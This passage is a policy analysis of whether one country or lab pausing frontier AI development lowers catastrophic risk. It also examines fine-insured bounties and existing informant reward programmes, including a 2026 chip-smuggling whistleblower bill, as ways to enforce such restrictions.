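The table gives the probability of catastrophe under several policies when the follower keeps racing. The first three columns of figures assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either finishes. The last column assumes that the follower carries on until it finishes too.

| What the leader does | Started by leader | Started by follower | Total | Total if the follower also finishes |
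|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power throughout, with 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps each month's risk under a ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

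A 12-month halt by the leader alone reduces the total from 80 to 29 per cent, and a mutual pause of the same length reduces it to 27. On these figures, a one-sided halt does make the world safer, and the rival's participation adds little to a halt of that length. The advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, because the leader can't stop alone for more than 12 months without falling behind. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the total to 7 per cent.

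Almost all of the benefit comes from the leader moving computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause. That safety research then protects every system the leader builds afterwards. If the leader sells the computing power to customers instead, the total falls only to 71 per cent.

The leader also restarts after 12 months and finishes first, using the extra chips it has accumulated. Gan's pause is therefore a delay in reaching very powerful AI, like the "pause" in the Leuven model, and its results do not apply to a permanent ban. If the leader never restarted, the follower would finish the race alone, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

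The 29 per cent assumes that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes. Gan suggests that this might happen through a "defensive intervention", which in practice would mean that the United States used its most powerful AI to stop or neutralise a Chinese project, but does not model how it would work. If the follower carries on, the leader's pause reduces the total only from 99 to 94 per cent, and opponents of a one-sided halt are nearly right that it makes no difference.

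The pause has a much larger effect in that case if the follower also becomes more careful. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the total after a one-sided pause would be 62 per cent. If it instead added half of the leader's safety discoveries to its own, the total would be 47 per cent. A government that halts alone and can't count on neutralising its rival would therefore have a strong reason to give its safety research away.

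The speed of development matters too. When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, the best one-sided pause leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 87 per cent in a race.

### Domestic rules that raise the total risk

The last two policies in the table, the ceiling and the rule about older models, are worse than a race. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end, when systems are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up and two countries run highly dangerous systems for longer. Each policy would look sensible to a government that considered only its own companies, because without a rival the ceiling reduces the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent and the rule about older models reduces it to 68.

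The AI Futures Project had recommended both kinds of rule, and considered a risk ceiling ideal if regulators could run it competently. It argued that time is most valuable late in development, when the risks are greatest and the AI systems are good enough to help with safety work. In its example, a ceiling reduced the risk from 75 to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan used those two numbers to set up his model, in which a ceiling produced a total risk of 97 per cent.

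The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when to delay. A delay near the end gives the leader its most useful months of safety research, but it also gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level. The AI Futures Project allows that spending more time at lower levels of capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. Gan ranks the early delay higher, but the ranking comes from one calibration and one form of each rule, so it is better evidence that a domestic ceiling can backfire than that it would.

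### Whether the rival speeds up

Gan fixes the follower's research programme in advance, so his model cannot show whether a rival would respond to a halt by trying harder. It does show that a halt can slow the follower, who goes from 16.7 units a month to 3.4 in the worked example as the leader's discoveries run out. The AI Futures Project likewise argues that if American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil, which means training their own systems on another model's output.

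The effect should be strongest for a country that plans to follow the leader. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes Chinese strategy as a "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years catching up in chip production, accepts weaker models in the meantime and tries to win on applications. If the leading country halted, a country with this strategy would have less to follow. But the head of Alibaba plans to reach superintelligence, which suggests that not everyone in China is content to follow.

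A rival can speed up only if it isn't already going as fast as it can. In the pause-or-race table, B races whether or not A stops, so A's halt changes who wins without changing B's effort. A real government might still spend more because winning now looked achievable, and investors and researchers might leave the country that stopped. If the follower in the worked example doubled its research on the day of the halt, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about eight. A government planning to stop alone would need to know whether its rival could double its research, and computing power would probably be the main limit.

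### The American limits on stem cell research

Countries have rarely restricted a science while others continued it. One of the better-studied cases began on 9 August 2001, when the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The limit lasted until March 2009. The objection was to destroying embryos, so nobody expected the policy to make the world safer, but it does provide evidence about how restricting research alone affects a country's scientific position.

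*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to estimate that American research fell 35 to 40 per cent short of the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States then recovered, mainly through researchers at elite institutions and Americans who worked with partners abroad. Estimates of the damage vary, and an analysis of peer-reviewed articles over the whole period found no significant effect on total American output.

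The policy was much weaker than a ban. It left private work legal, and Brickley reported in *Universities Segregate Stem Cell Research* that private and state money was arriving for work on the new cell lines. It also allowed the first federal funding of research on human embryonic stem cells, as Furman and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their study. A law that closed every American frontier laboratory would leave researchers there no comparable way to continue, so the loss of position would probably be larger.

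In Gan's model, the follower learns from the leader, but a leader that is overtaken learns nothing from its rival. American stem cell scientists, however, were able to regain ground partly by collaborating with foreign scientists. A leading country that had halted its AI research might also regain ground if its rival published its work, but a government that believed it was winning a contest for military dominance would have little reason to allow publication.

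A two-year delay was also tolerable in stem cell science because the field had no finish line, whereas the whole contest in Gan's main case takes 18 months. A shortfall in American output does not show that foreign laboratories did more than they would have done anyway, so the case is not evidence that rivals speed up.

A restriction can also redirect research. The bioethicists Loike and Fischbach argued in an opinion article, *Benefits of the stem cell ban*, that the American limits encouraged scientists to develop new stem cell techniques, though these might have come anyway. The equivalent in AI would be a halt that moved talented researchers into safety work, which is where Gan's paused leader gets most of its benefit.

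### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Companies face the same choice as states, and Anthropic once promised to stop alone if it had to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

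Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

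Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses alone would lose its position without benefiting the world. This would follow even if rivals only continued and did not speed up. The argument is a prediction, since the policy acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic did not estimate how much a leader's pause would slow the companies that learn from it. If diffusion is as important as Gan supposes, the developers with the weakest protections would set a slower pace than Anthropic had been setting.

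A promise to stop alone may also influence others before anyone has to keep it. GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary commitment by a few firms can thus become a duty for their competitors, although those laws did not copy the promise to pause. Anthropic still counts on setting an example, but its policy no longer commits it to follow its recommendations for the industry when others do not.

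Anthropic still makes narrower promises. If it has a model that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. The first promise resembles Gan's result that a lead gives a country time to stop. But it applies only to a clear leader, so if several companies are close together, it doesn't require any of them to pause.

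In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Felstead agrees that one laboratory stopping would achieve little, but adds that it would be lawful. He says an agreement between competitors to stop could break American antitrust law, which treats most deals to limit output as illegal whatever their purpose.

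Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had filed for a stock market listing three days before the call and released new models five days after. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its position. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry's claims, objected that faster programming under human supervision is very different from AI that improves itself.

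The offer may have been sincere despite the new models. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that prefers a mutual pause still races until the others agree to stop. But a company that wanted only publicity would do the same, so rivals have little evidence that such an offer is sincere until someone can check who has stopped.

Congress could require every American developer to stop at the same point, a remedy that has no equivalent between countries. Felstead thinks such a law would largely remove the antitrust problem. No American company would lose ground to another by obeying it, but all of them could lose ground to developers in China.

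## The proposal to fine AI researchers and pay whoever reports them

A government that outlaws frontier research has to find the people who carry on in secret, and its police may not recognise an illegal training run. A fine-insured bounty would reward anyone who finds them. An offender pays a large fine, compulsory insurance guarantees the payment, and whoever proves the offence receives a bounty from the fine. Supporters think the scheme would stop dangerous AI research at home and could also stop it abroad, but the case for using it at home is much stronger.

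### From criminal law to AI

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private individuals investigate crimes, prosecute offenders and keep the fines. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, they reasoned that an enforcer who keeps the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fuller system in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018). Everyone would have to carry insurance against at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Fines would replace prison for every crime except going without insurance, and bounty hunters would compete to gather evidence and win convictions. Hanson worried that police officers protect one another, and he expected competition to reduce this because a hunter could earn a bounty by exposing an officer or another hunter.

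Andrew Quinn applied the scheme to AI in a 2022 post and returned to it in a 2025 report that he says an AI drafted. The website Extinction Bounties develops the idea in a series of essays, some unfinished. They argue that Hanson's system is too harsh for everyday offences, where discretion and the occasional warning are valuable, and that bounties should be used only against technologies that might end humanity. The site's *Next Steps* calls the method "still a radical idea" and recommends small pilot schemes first.

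### The offence, the fine and the insurance

Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would allow existing AI models and products built on them, but punish the training of more powerful models. It suggests leaving the exact boundary "a little fuzzy". That is a poor basis for a criminal law, because people need to know in advance what is forbidden, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. A limit on computing operations, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be clearer but would not cover advances that need less computing power.

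Hanson would set the fine at the harm an offence does to society divided by the chance of catching the offender, with an allowance for the cost of enforcement. For human extinction, this gives an absurdly large fine. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* multiplies $10 million per life by 8.2 billion people and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which gives $82 billion even before dividing by the chance of detection. The essay proposes about $1 million per person instead, which bounty hunters could claim again, perhaps every day, if the work continued.

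The lower figure makes sense because deterrence depends on what the offender gains, not on what the world might lose. Suppose a researcher would earn $300,000 a year more from illegal frontier work than from the next best job. A $1 million fine would outweigh the extra pay once the chance of paying it exceeds 30 per cent a year. The employer could offer to pay the fine, so repeated fines matter. Fining 100 people $1 million each per day would cost a laboratory $100 million a day.

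Insurance covers fines that offenders can't afford, and insurers charge more to clients they consider likelier to be fined. In the littering example in Extinction Bounties' *The Hook*, an insurer that charges $10 a year to cover a $1,000 fine breaks even if one client in a hundred has to pay it. By the same arithmetic, cover against a $1 million fine would cost $10 a year for a web developer with a one-in-100,000 chance of having to pay, and $300,000 for a researcher with a 30 per cent chance. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* expects insurers to charge less to clients who accept audits and share their logs, which would make those who refuse look more suspicious. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* points out that if an insurer then dropped a client, bounty hunters would know whom to investigate.

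This works best if everyone has to buy insurance, but Extinction Bounties does not settle whether to require it. Its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* calls requiring insurance for the whole population overkill and proposes jailing offenders who cannot pay. But if insurance were voluntary, the most determined offenders could avoid scrutiny by not applying.

Insurers may not want the business either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a wide withdrawal from AI risk in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those exclusions apply to damage, not fines, but they suggest insurers find the risk hard to price. If insurers turned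 away everyone who worked with AI, a refusal of insurance would no longer distinguish a secret laboratory from a hospital's software team.

### The chance that somebody talks

A large project needs many employees, and any of them could claim the bounty. If each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of reporting the project, and they all decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

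Quinn's 2025 report relies on this formula but misprints it. If each of 100 employees has a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that everyone stays silent is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is 63 per cent. That rises to 95 per cent if each employee's chance is 3 per cent.

| Chance that each person reports | 10 staff | 100 staff | 1,000 staff |
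|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* concludes that large conspiracies are almost certain to fail. The arithmetic is right for independent decisions, but colleagues do not decide independently, because they share an employer and a government, and a secret project can choose its staff for loyalty. If each person in a 100-person project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, about 63 per cent of such projects would produce a report. If instead nobody in nine out of ten projects would ever report, and everyone in the tenth had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the average person's chance would still be 1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of projects would produce a report. If all 100 people in a project always made the same decision, the figure would be 1 per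 cent.

Employees also think about what their colleagues will do. *The Gist* describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but reporting is the dominant choice only if the bounty outweighs losing the job and any punishment for talking. With a smaller bounty, the employees are in a trust game, where each does best to stay silent unless they expect a colleague to talk, in which case they want to report first and avoid the fine. A project might therefore last for years and then collapse within a day once employees start to expect a report.

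The size of *p* matters even more than independence. An American engineer who reports an American company risks their career, but if a Chinese engineer reported a government project to the United States, China could treat it as espionage. The top row of the table might therefore be the realistic one. A report would also help only if it contained enough evidence to convict somebody.

### Taking the scheme abroad

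Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* accepts that a national scheme could drive projects into "safe havens" whose governments might welcome them. It favors a treaty under which every country would punish the same research. If that proved too difficult, a coalition such as the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could pass matching laws. If that also failed, the United States could apply its own law to researchers in other countries.

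A treaty could put a penalty on both sides, which can make mutual restraint an equilibrium. But it needs the consent of the governments whose choices the bounties are supposed to change. Extinction Bounties also proposes that local courts hear the cases, and a government that broke the treaty in secret would be unlikely to let its courts convict the people working for it. Informants would need a way to take their evidence to another country or an international body.

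The suggested coalition does not include China. It could still help, because an American company could not escape the ban by moving to Toronto or Tokyo, but it would do little to change the Chinese government's choice.

Extinction Bounties' *The "you can't stop progress" fallacy* goes further, claiming that fines could move the world to a different Nash equilibrium without international cooperation by making dangerous research more expensive everywhere. That depends on whether anyone can collect the fines.

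Suppose the researcher who gains $300,000 a year from frontier work faces a 60 per cent chance each year that a court will order him to pay the $1 million fine, wherever he lives. His expected annual loss is $600,000 multiplied by the chance that the enforcer can collect and by the share of the fine he has to pay himself. The percentages in the table are illustrative.

| Researcher | Chance of collection | Share his government pays | Expected loss per year |
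|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the enforcer's country | 100% | 0% | $600,000 |
| Lives abroad, but often visits or keeps savings there | 60% | 0% | $360,000 |
| The same, but his government helps him | 60% | 90% | $36,000 |
| Lives abroad and rarely visits | 5% | 0% | $30,000 |
| Lives abroad and never comes within reach | 0% | 0% | $0 |

The researcher expects to lose more than he gains only in the first two rows. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter a researcher who rarely visits, and no fine could deter one who never goes anywhere it can be enforced.

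The home government could probably afford to pay its researchers' fines. *Making It Global* estimates that the policy would affect a few thousand top researchers worldwide. Paying a $1 million fine for each of 1,000 researchers would cost $1 billion, a small fraction of what Alibaba alone plans to invest. Daily fines would be ruinous to cover, but the government could then tell its researchers to stay in the country and pay them more to do so.

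A scientist who stays at home because it is unsafe to visit the United States or its allies still misses conferences and loses collaborators and future jobs. Some scientists would change fields or emigrate, and their government would then face higher wages and slower progress.

The difficulty of collecting fines also discourages informants. Extinction Bounties promises that anyone in the world can earn a bounty, but the money comes from the offender. If the chance of collection is 5 per cent, a $1 million bounty is worth $50,000 on average, even to an informant with perfect evidence, and few people would risk prison for that. The enforcer could pay informants from its own treasury, but then the offender would lose nothing.

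In the pause-or-race table, suppose that A's bounty law deters its own researchers and lowers B's payoff by 0.2 through higher wages and lost staff. B would get 3.8 by racing alone and 3 by joining the pause, so it would race. A would have imposed a one-sided penalty on itself and changed little else.

### Foreign courts and blocking statutes

International law gives a state much more freedom to make laws about events abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Congress could argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten Americans, and make building it a crime under American law, but American police still could not arrest a researcher in Hangzhou or seize his savings there.

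To try a researcher who lives abroad, American prosecutors would have to request extradition, which usually requires a treaty and an act that is a crime in both countries. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. A third country would normally refuse too if frontier research were legal there, but a coalition of countries with matching laws would at least make travel riskier for the researcher. American federal courts generally cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so a researcher who stayed away could not be convicted and nobody would earn a bounty. Congress could use civil penalties instead, but courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so the United States could collect only from property within its own reach or that of a cooperative ally.

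*Making It Global* points out that the United States already applies its foreign bribery laws, sanctions and export controls to conduct abroad. These laws are effective abroad because their targets want something American, such as investors, dollar payments or technology. A bank that loses access to dollars may not survive, but a scientist in a Chinese state laboratory may have no American assets, and his salary does not depend on American customers.

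Extinction Bounties also claims that insurance would stop state actors from escaping through sovereign immunity, which generally protects a government from being sued in another country's courts. But an insurer pays only for its clients, and a government laboratory outside the scheme has no reason to buy insurance.

Governments can also resist with blocking statutes, which forbid people and companies from obeying certain foreign laws. The European Union adopted one in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It makes foreign judgments based on those sanctions unenforceable in the EU and lets Europeans sue for losses the sanctions cause them. Many large European companies still left Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in America.

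A blocking statute would work better for researchers whose jobs and property are at home. China introduced blocking rules in 2021, and its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year lets Chinese citizens and organisations sue those who carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. An insurer with business in China might therefore have to choose which country's law to obey. China's Data Security Law also forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so an employee who sent them training records could be breaking Chinese law.

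*Making It Global* calls armed conflict over the scheme very unlikely because it would affect so few people. That is probably right, but a government can retaliate in other ways. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Much of the retaliation fell on Canada, although it had acted for an ally. China detained two Canadians days after the arrest and held them until September 2021, when Meng was allowed to go home.

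### Hush money and the size of the bounty

Even within one country, a bounty hunter who finds an illegal project might prefer to take a bribe rather than report it. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a laboratory facing a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million. If the laboratory offers him $15 million to keep quiet, he gets $5 million more than the bounty and it pays $35 million less than the fine. Any bribe between $10 million and $50 million leaves both better off.

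In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019), Hanson replies that such bargains are risky. Another hunter may find the same evidence, the first may come back for more money, and a supposed blackmailer may be recording the conversation to prove the offence. Where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. He admits that the ban might not be easy to enforce.

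If the bounty hunter received the whole fine, he would gain nothing by staying silent. But then an offender could arrange for a friend to report him and return the money. *The Gist* treats self-reporting as an advantage. In its story, a drug dealer reports himself, gets his fine back and gains immunity, which helps to break up his gang. A laboratory that meant to continue its research could use the same rule to recover almost all the money it paid in fines.

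Hanson would pay no bounty to offenders who turn themselves in, but an offender could get around that by having a friend pose as a bounty hunter. A colluding offender loses money only if the state keeps part of the fine, but keeping part of it also makes hush money profitable. A legislature could compromise on the state's share and have suspicious claims investigated, though the state would then need some of the public investigators the scheme was meant to replace.

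### Too much enforcement, and the wrong targets

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, objected to Becker and Stigler's plan on other grounds. Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm and a public agency catches one offender in ten. A $10 million fine then makes the average penalty equal to the harm, and the government saves money by employing few investigators. But if private hunters could keep the fine, they would spend up to $10 million on each conviction. They would catch more offenders than the agency did, but would spend more than the extra deterrence was worth.

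Hanson avoids this by setting the bounty below the fine, which brings back the problem of hush money. A supporter of extinction bounties could reply that humanity's survival justifies any amount of effort. That may be true of effort spent on real offenders, but some of the effort would be directed at innocent people.

*The Catches* argues that bounty hunters would make few baseless accusations because they receive nothing without a conviction. Under Becker and Stigler's plan, they would also have to pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. These rules discourage weak cases but make convincing false evidence more valuable. Landes and Posner note that England relied on bounties for centuries, then gradually abandoned them during the nineteenth century. In the 1750s, a London gang led by Stephen MacDaniel tricked young men into a robbery so that its members could prosecute them and collect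 the reward. A vaguely defined AI offence would make abuse easier, and an engineer could spend months fighting a charge that eventually failed.

Researchers who try to make AI safer would be especially exposed to these fines. They often need to train or modify powerful models, and because they publish their methods, they would be easier to catch than a secret laboratory. A rival or an opponent of restraint could also deliberately target them with accusations. Penalising them would undermine a one-sided halt, because in Gan's model most of the halt's benefit comes from the safety research done during it. *The Catches* acknowledges the danger and calls for careful drafting to protect legitimate work, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the offence vague.

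### The danger of violence

A bounty on someone the courts cannot reach can encourage abduction or vigilante violence. Extinction Bounties describes its proposals as theoretical and says they do not invite private policing or unlawful conduct. Hanson would make bounty hunters liable for any harm they caused. But compensation cannot bring back someone a hunter kills, and liability deters only hunters whom a court can reach and punish.

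Governments already put bounties on people abroad. In December 2023 the Hong Kong authorities offered HK$1 million, about US$128,000, for help in capturing exiled democracy activists (Reason, 2024). In June 2023 gunmen in Canada killed Hardeep Singh Nijjar, a Sikh separatist with an Indian bounty on his head (Reason, 2024). Canadian officials accused India of arranging the killing, which India denies. A government that offered a bounty on AI researchers would find it harder to condemn other governments' bounties, though neither case proves that such a bounty would lead to violence.

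Human rights groups call such campaigns transnational repression. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* lists killings abroad, threats against relatives and the use of extradition agreements against political opponents as examples. Human Rights Watch says governments must respect human rights abroad as well as at home. A fine imposed by a fair court is very different from an attack on a dissident. But kidnapping is a crime almost everywhere, and a state violates another country's sovereignty if its agents seize someone there without that country's consent. The targets would also include people whose work is legal where they live and who had no say in the law against it. A legislature that adopted bounties would at least have to pay only for evidence and refuse payment whenever anyone had used force or threats.

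## Cash rewards that governments already pay to informants

Several US federal agencies already pay informants a share of the money they recover from offenders, and the State Department uses public funds to buy information about terrorists and hostile governments. These programmes have worked well against companies, but they can do much less when the offender is beyond the reach of US authorities.

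### Paying informants out of the penalty

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when they volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that informants normally get the full 30 per cent if that is likely to be no more than $5 million. They may receive less if they took part in the offence, waited too long to report it or obstructed their company's own reporting system.

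In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million, and turned down 275 other claimants. The yearly total varies widely because a few large cases dominate it. A year earlier the SEC had awarded over $255 million to 47 people, two of whom shared about $98 million, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents informants.

Informants do not have to be American or live in the United States. In 2014 the SEC awarded more than $30 million to someone living abroad. It may also pay more when a case has foreign elements, because its staff have more trouble finding evidence abroad. Most tips in fiscal 2025 came from within the United States. The SEC does not give a total for the rest, but the leading foreign sources were Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. China had not been among the top five a year earlier, according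 to Outten & Golden, another law firm. Some people in China are therefore willing to report to an American regulator, though reporting securities fraud is much less dangerous than reporting on a state laboratory.

A foreign informant can earn an American reward but have no American legal remedy for losing a job over it. Liu Meng-Lin, who worked in compliance for the German company Siemens in China, said the company had dismissed him for raising concerns about bribery. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the American law against retaliation did not cover him because the events had taken place abroad.

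Good evidence does not guarantee payment either. In one fiscal 2025 case, an informant identified key witnesses, explained complicated transactions and saved SEC staff a lot of time. The informant received nothing when the SEC issued its order, because the agency had not collected any money from the offender.

The False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, lets private citizens sue people who defraud the federal government. An informant receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 per cent if it does not. The Justice Department reported more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments under the act in fiscal 2025, when informants filed a record 1,297 suits. But the act applies only if the government lost money, either by paying a false bill or by not receiving money it was owed. It therefore covers a technology company that evades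 tariffs, but usually not one that smuggles chips out of the country.

The Treasury's programme covers violations of sanctions and money-laundering laws and also pays 10 to 30 per cent of penalties above $1 million. It reaches foreign companies that need American banks. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. However, most cases under the 2018 export control law fall outside the programme, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), an article by a law firm that would gain clients from a new programme. Someone who exposed a company for shipping chips to a sanctioned laboratory might therefore not qualify for a Treasury reward, even though exposing the bank that moved the laboratory's money could earn one.

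A Justice Department pilot scheme fills part of this gap. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists it as an option for people who know of export violations. It can pay up to 30 per cent of the first $100 million that an offender forfeits, so it too depends on obtaining the offender's assets.

### Whether rewards expose and deter offences

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies. In other industries they exposed 14 per cent. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

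Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used a stronger design in 2021. Federal courts in some regions have interpreted the False Claims Act more generously towards informants than courts in others, and the researchers compared outcomes when the expected reward changed. Larger rewards led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. They also increased the share of suits that the government joined and the share that ended in settlements. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted bad cases.

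Rewards also seem to deter offences. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated that the SEC programme, which Congress created in 2010, reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 per cent, using companies already exposed to similar state laws as a comparison group. Their estimate relies on indirect measures because nobody can observe undetected fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis had better data from Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which records every payment. In the cases he studied, settlements of about $1.9 billion led to savings of roughly $19 billion over five years as providers stopped billing improperly. He chose large, successful cases, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less.

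In 2014, British financial regulators said they had seen no evidence that rewards brought them more or better information. Most of this research came later, and it makes their position harder to defend.

But poor tips take time to handle. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them, after sending over 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose from about 11,000 to 15,000 between the two years. The SEC can bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. Someone who sends thousands of useless tips without claiming an award can still waste the agency's time.

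All of this evidence is about companies that American courts could fine. It supports using rewards to enforce a domestic ban, but it does not show that a reward would deter a foreign government.

### The bill to reward reports of chip smuggling

Congress has considered a similar programme for export controls, including those that keep advanced AI chips from China. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would let the Commerce Department give informants 10 to 30 per cent of any fine it collected because of their information. The fines would go into a fund that would pay for the awards and for investigating reports. In June, Representative Thomas Kean proposed a somewhat different version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Kean, 2026), which would also reward reports of violations that took place before the law came into force.

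| | Senate version | Kean's version |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 10–30% of the fine collected, if Commerce chooses to pay | 10–30% of the fine collected, and Commerce must pay |
| Smallest fine that qualifies | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Money the fund keeps at the end of the year | Enough for estimated outstanding awards | At least $100 million, or more if pending awards require it |
| Informants who report together | Equal shares | Commerce decides the shares |

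The rewards could be large. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* reports that the Commerce Department's export penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. If informants had been responsible for every case, they would have earned between $1.6 million and $4.8 million in 2024 and between $32 million and $97 million in 2025. The $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, could have brought an informant $25 million to $76 million. In its *Issue Brief*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, expects the programme to pay for itself through new penalties.

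Mondaq's other examples of large penalties are Cadence, an American software company, and Bosch, a German company with a large American business. These companies pay because they want to keep operating in the United States. A smuggler using a shell company with only a mailing address in a third country can close it before Commerce collects anything. The informant, whose award is a percentage of the money collected, would then receive nothing.

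The Senate bill would allow non-citizens to claim rewards. They could report anonymously through a lawyer, though Commerce could require their names before paying. The bill excludes individuals on certain government sanctions and export lists, but it does not exclude everyone who works for a listed organisation. It also excludes information obtained by breaking American criminal law, but does not mention foreign law. An engineer at a listed Chinese company might therefore qualify even if sending the evidence broke Chinese law.

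An informant who suffered retaliation could sue in an American court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. Whistleblower.law says these rights would cover certain foreign informants, but the bill does not state that they apply to events abroad, which was the obstacle in Liu's case. Even if they did apply abroad, an American judge could not make a company in Shenzhen give someone a job back. Commerce could also share an informant's identity with foreign police, subject to any assurances of confidentiality it thought appropriate. Sharing it may help an investigation in Singapore or Malaysia, but it gives an informant another reason to stay silent.

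The bill has broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 43 to 1 in April (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent (Bill Sponsor, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Kean wanted to attach his version to the annual defence bill. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three other chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to include in the final defence package, but did not mention this one. It did not appear to have become law by then.

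More tips would help only if the Commerce Department could act on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle. The administration asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. In December, Common Dreams' *Khanna Calls to Impeach Trump Commerce Secretary* (2026) relayed a CBS News report in which unnamed sources said that the department had cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after meetings with the company's executives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senators that he had nothing to hide. If rewards depend on fines, informants will be paid only when the department is willing to impose them.

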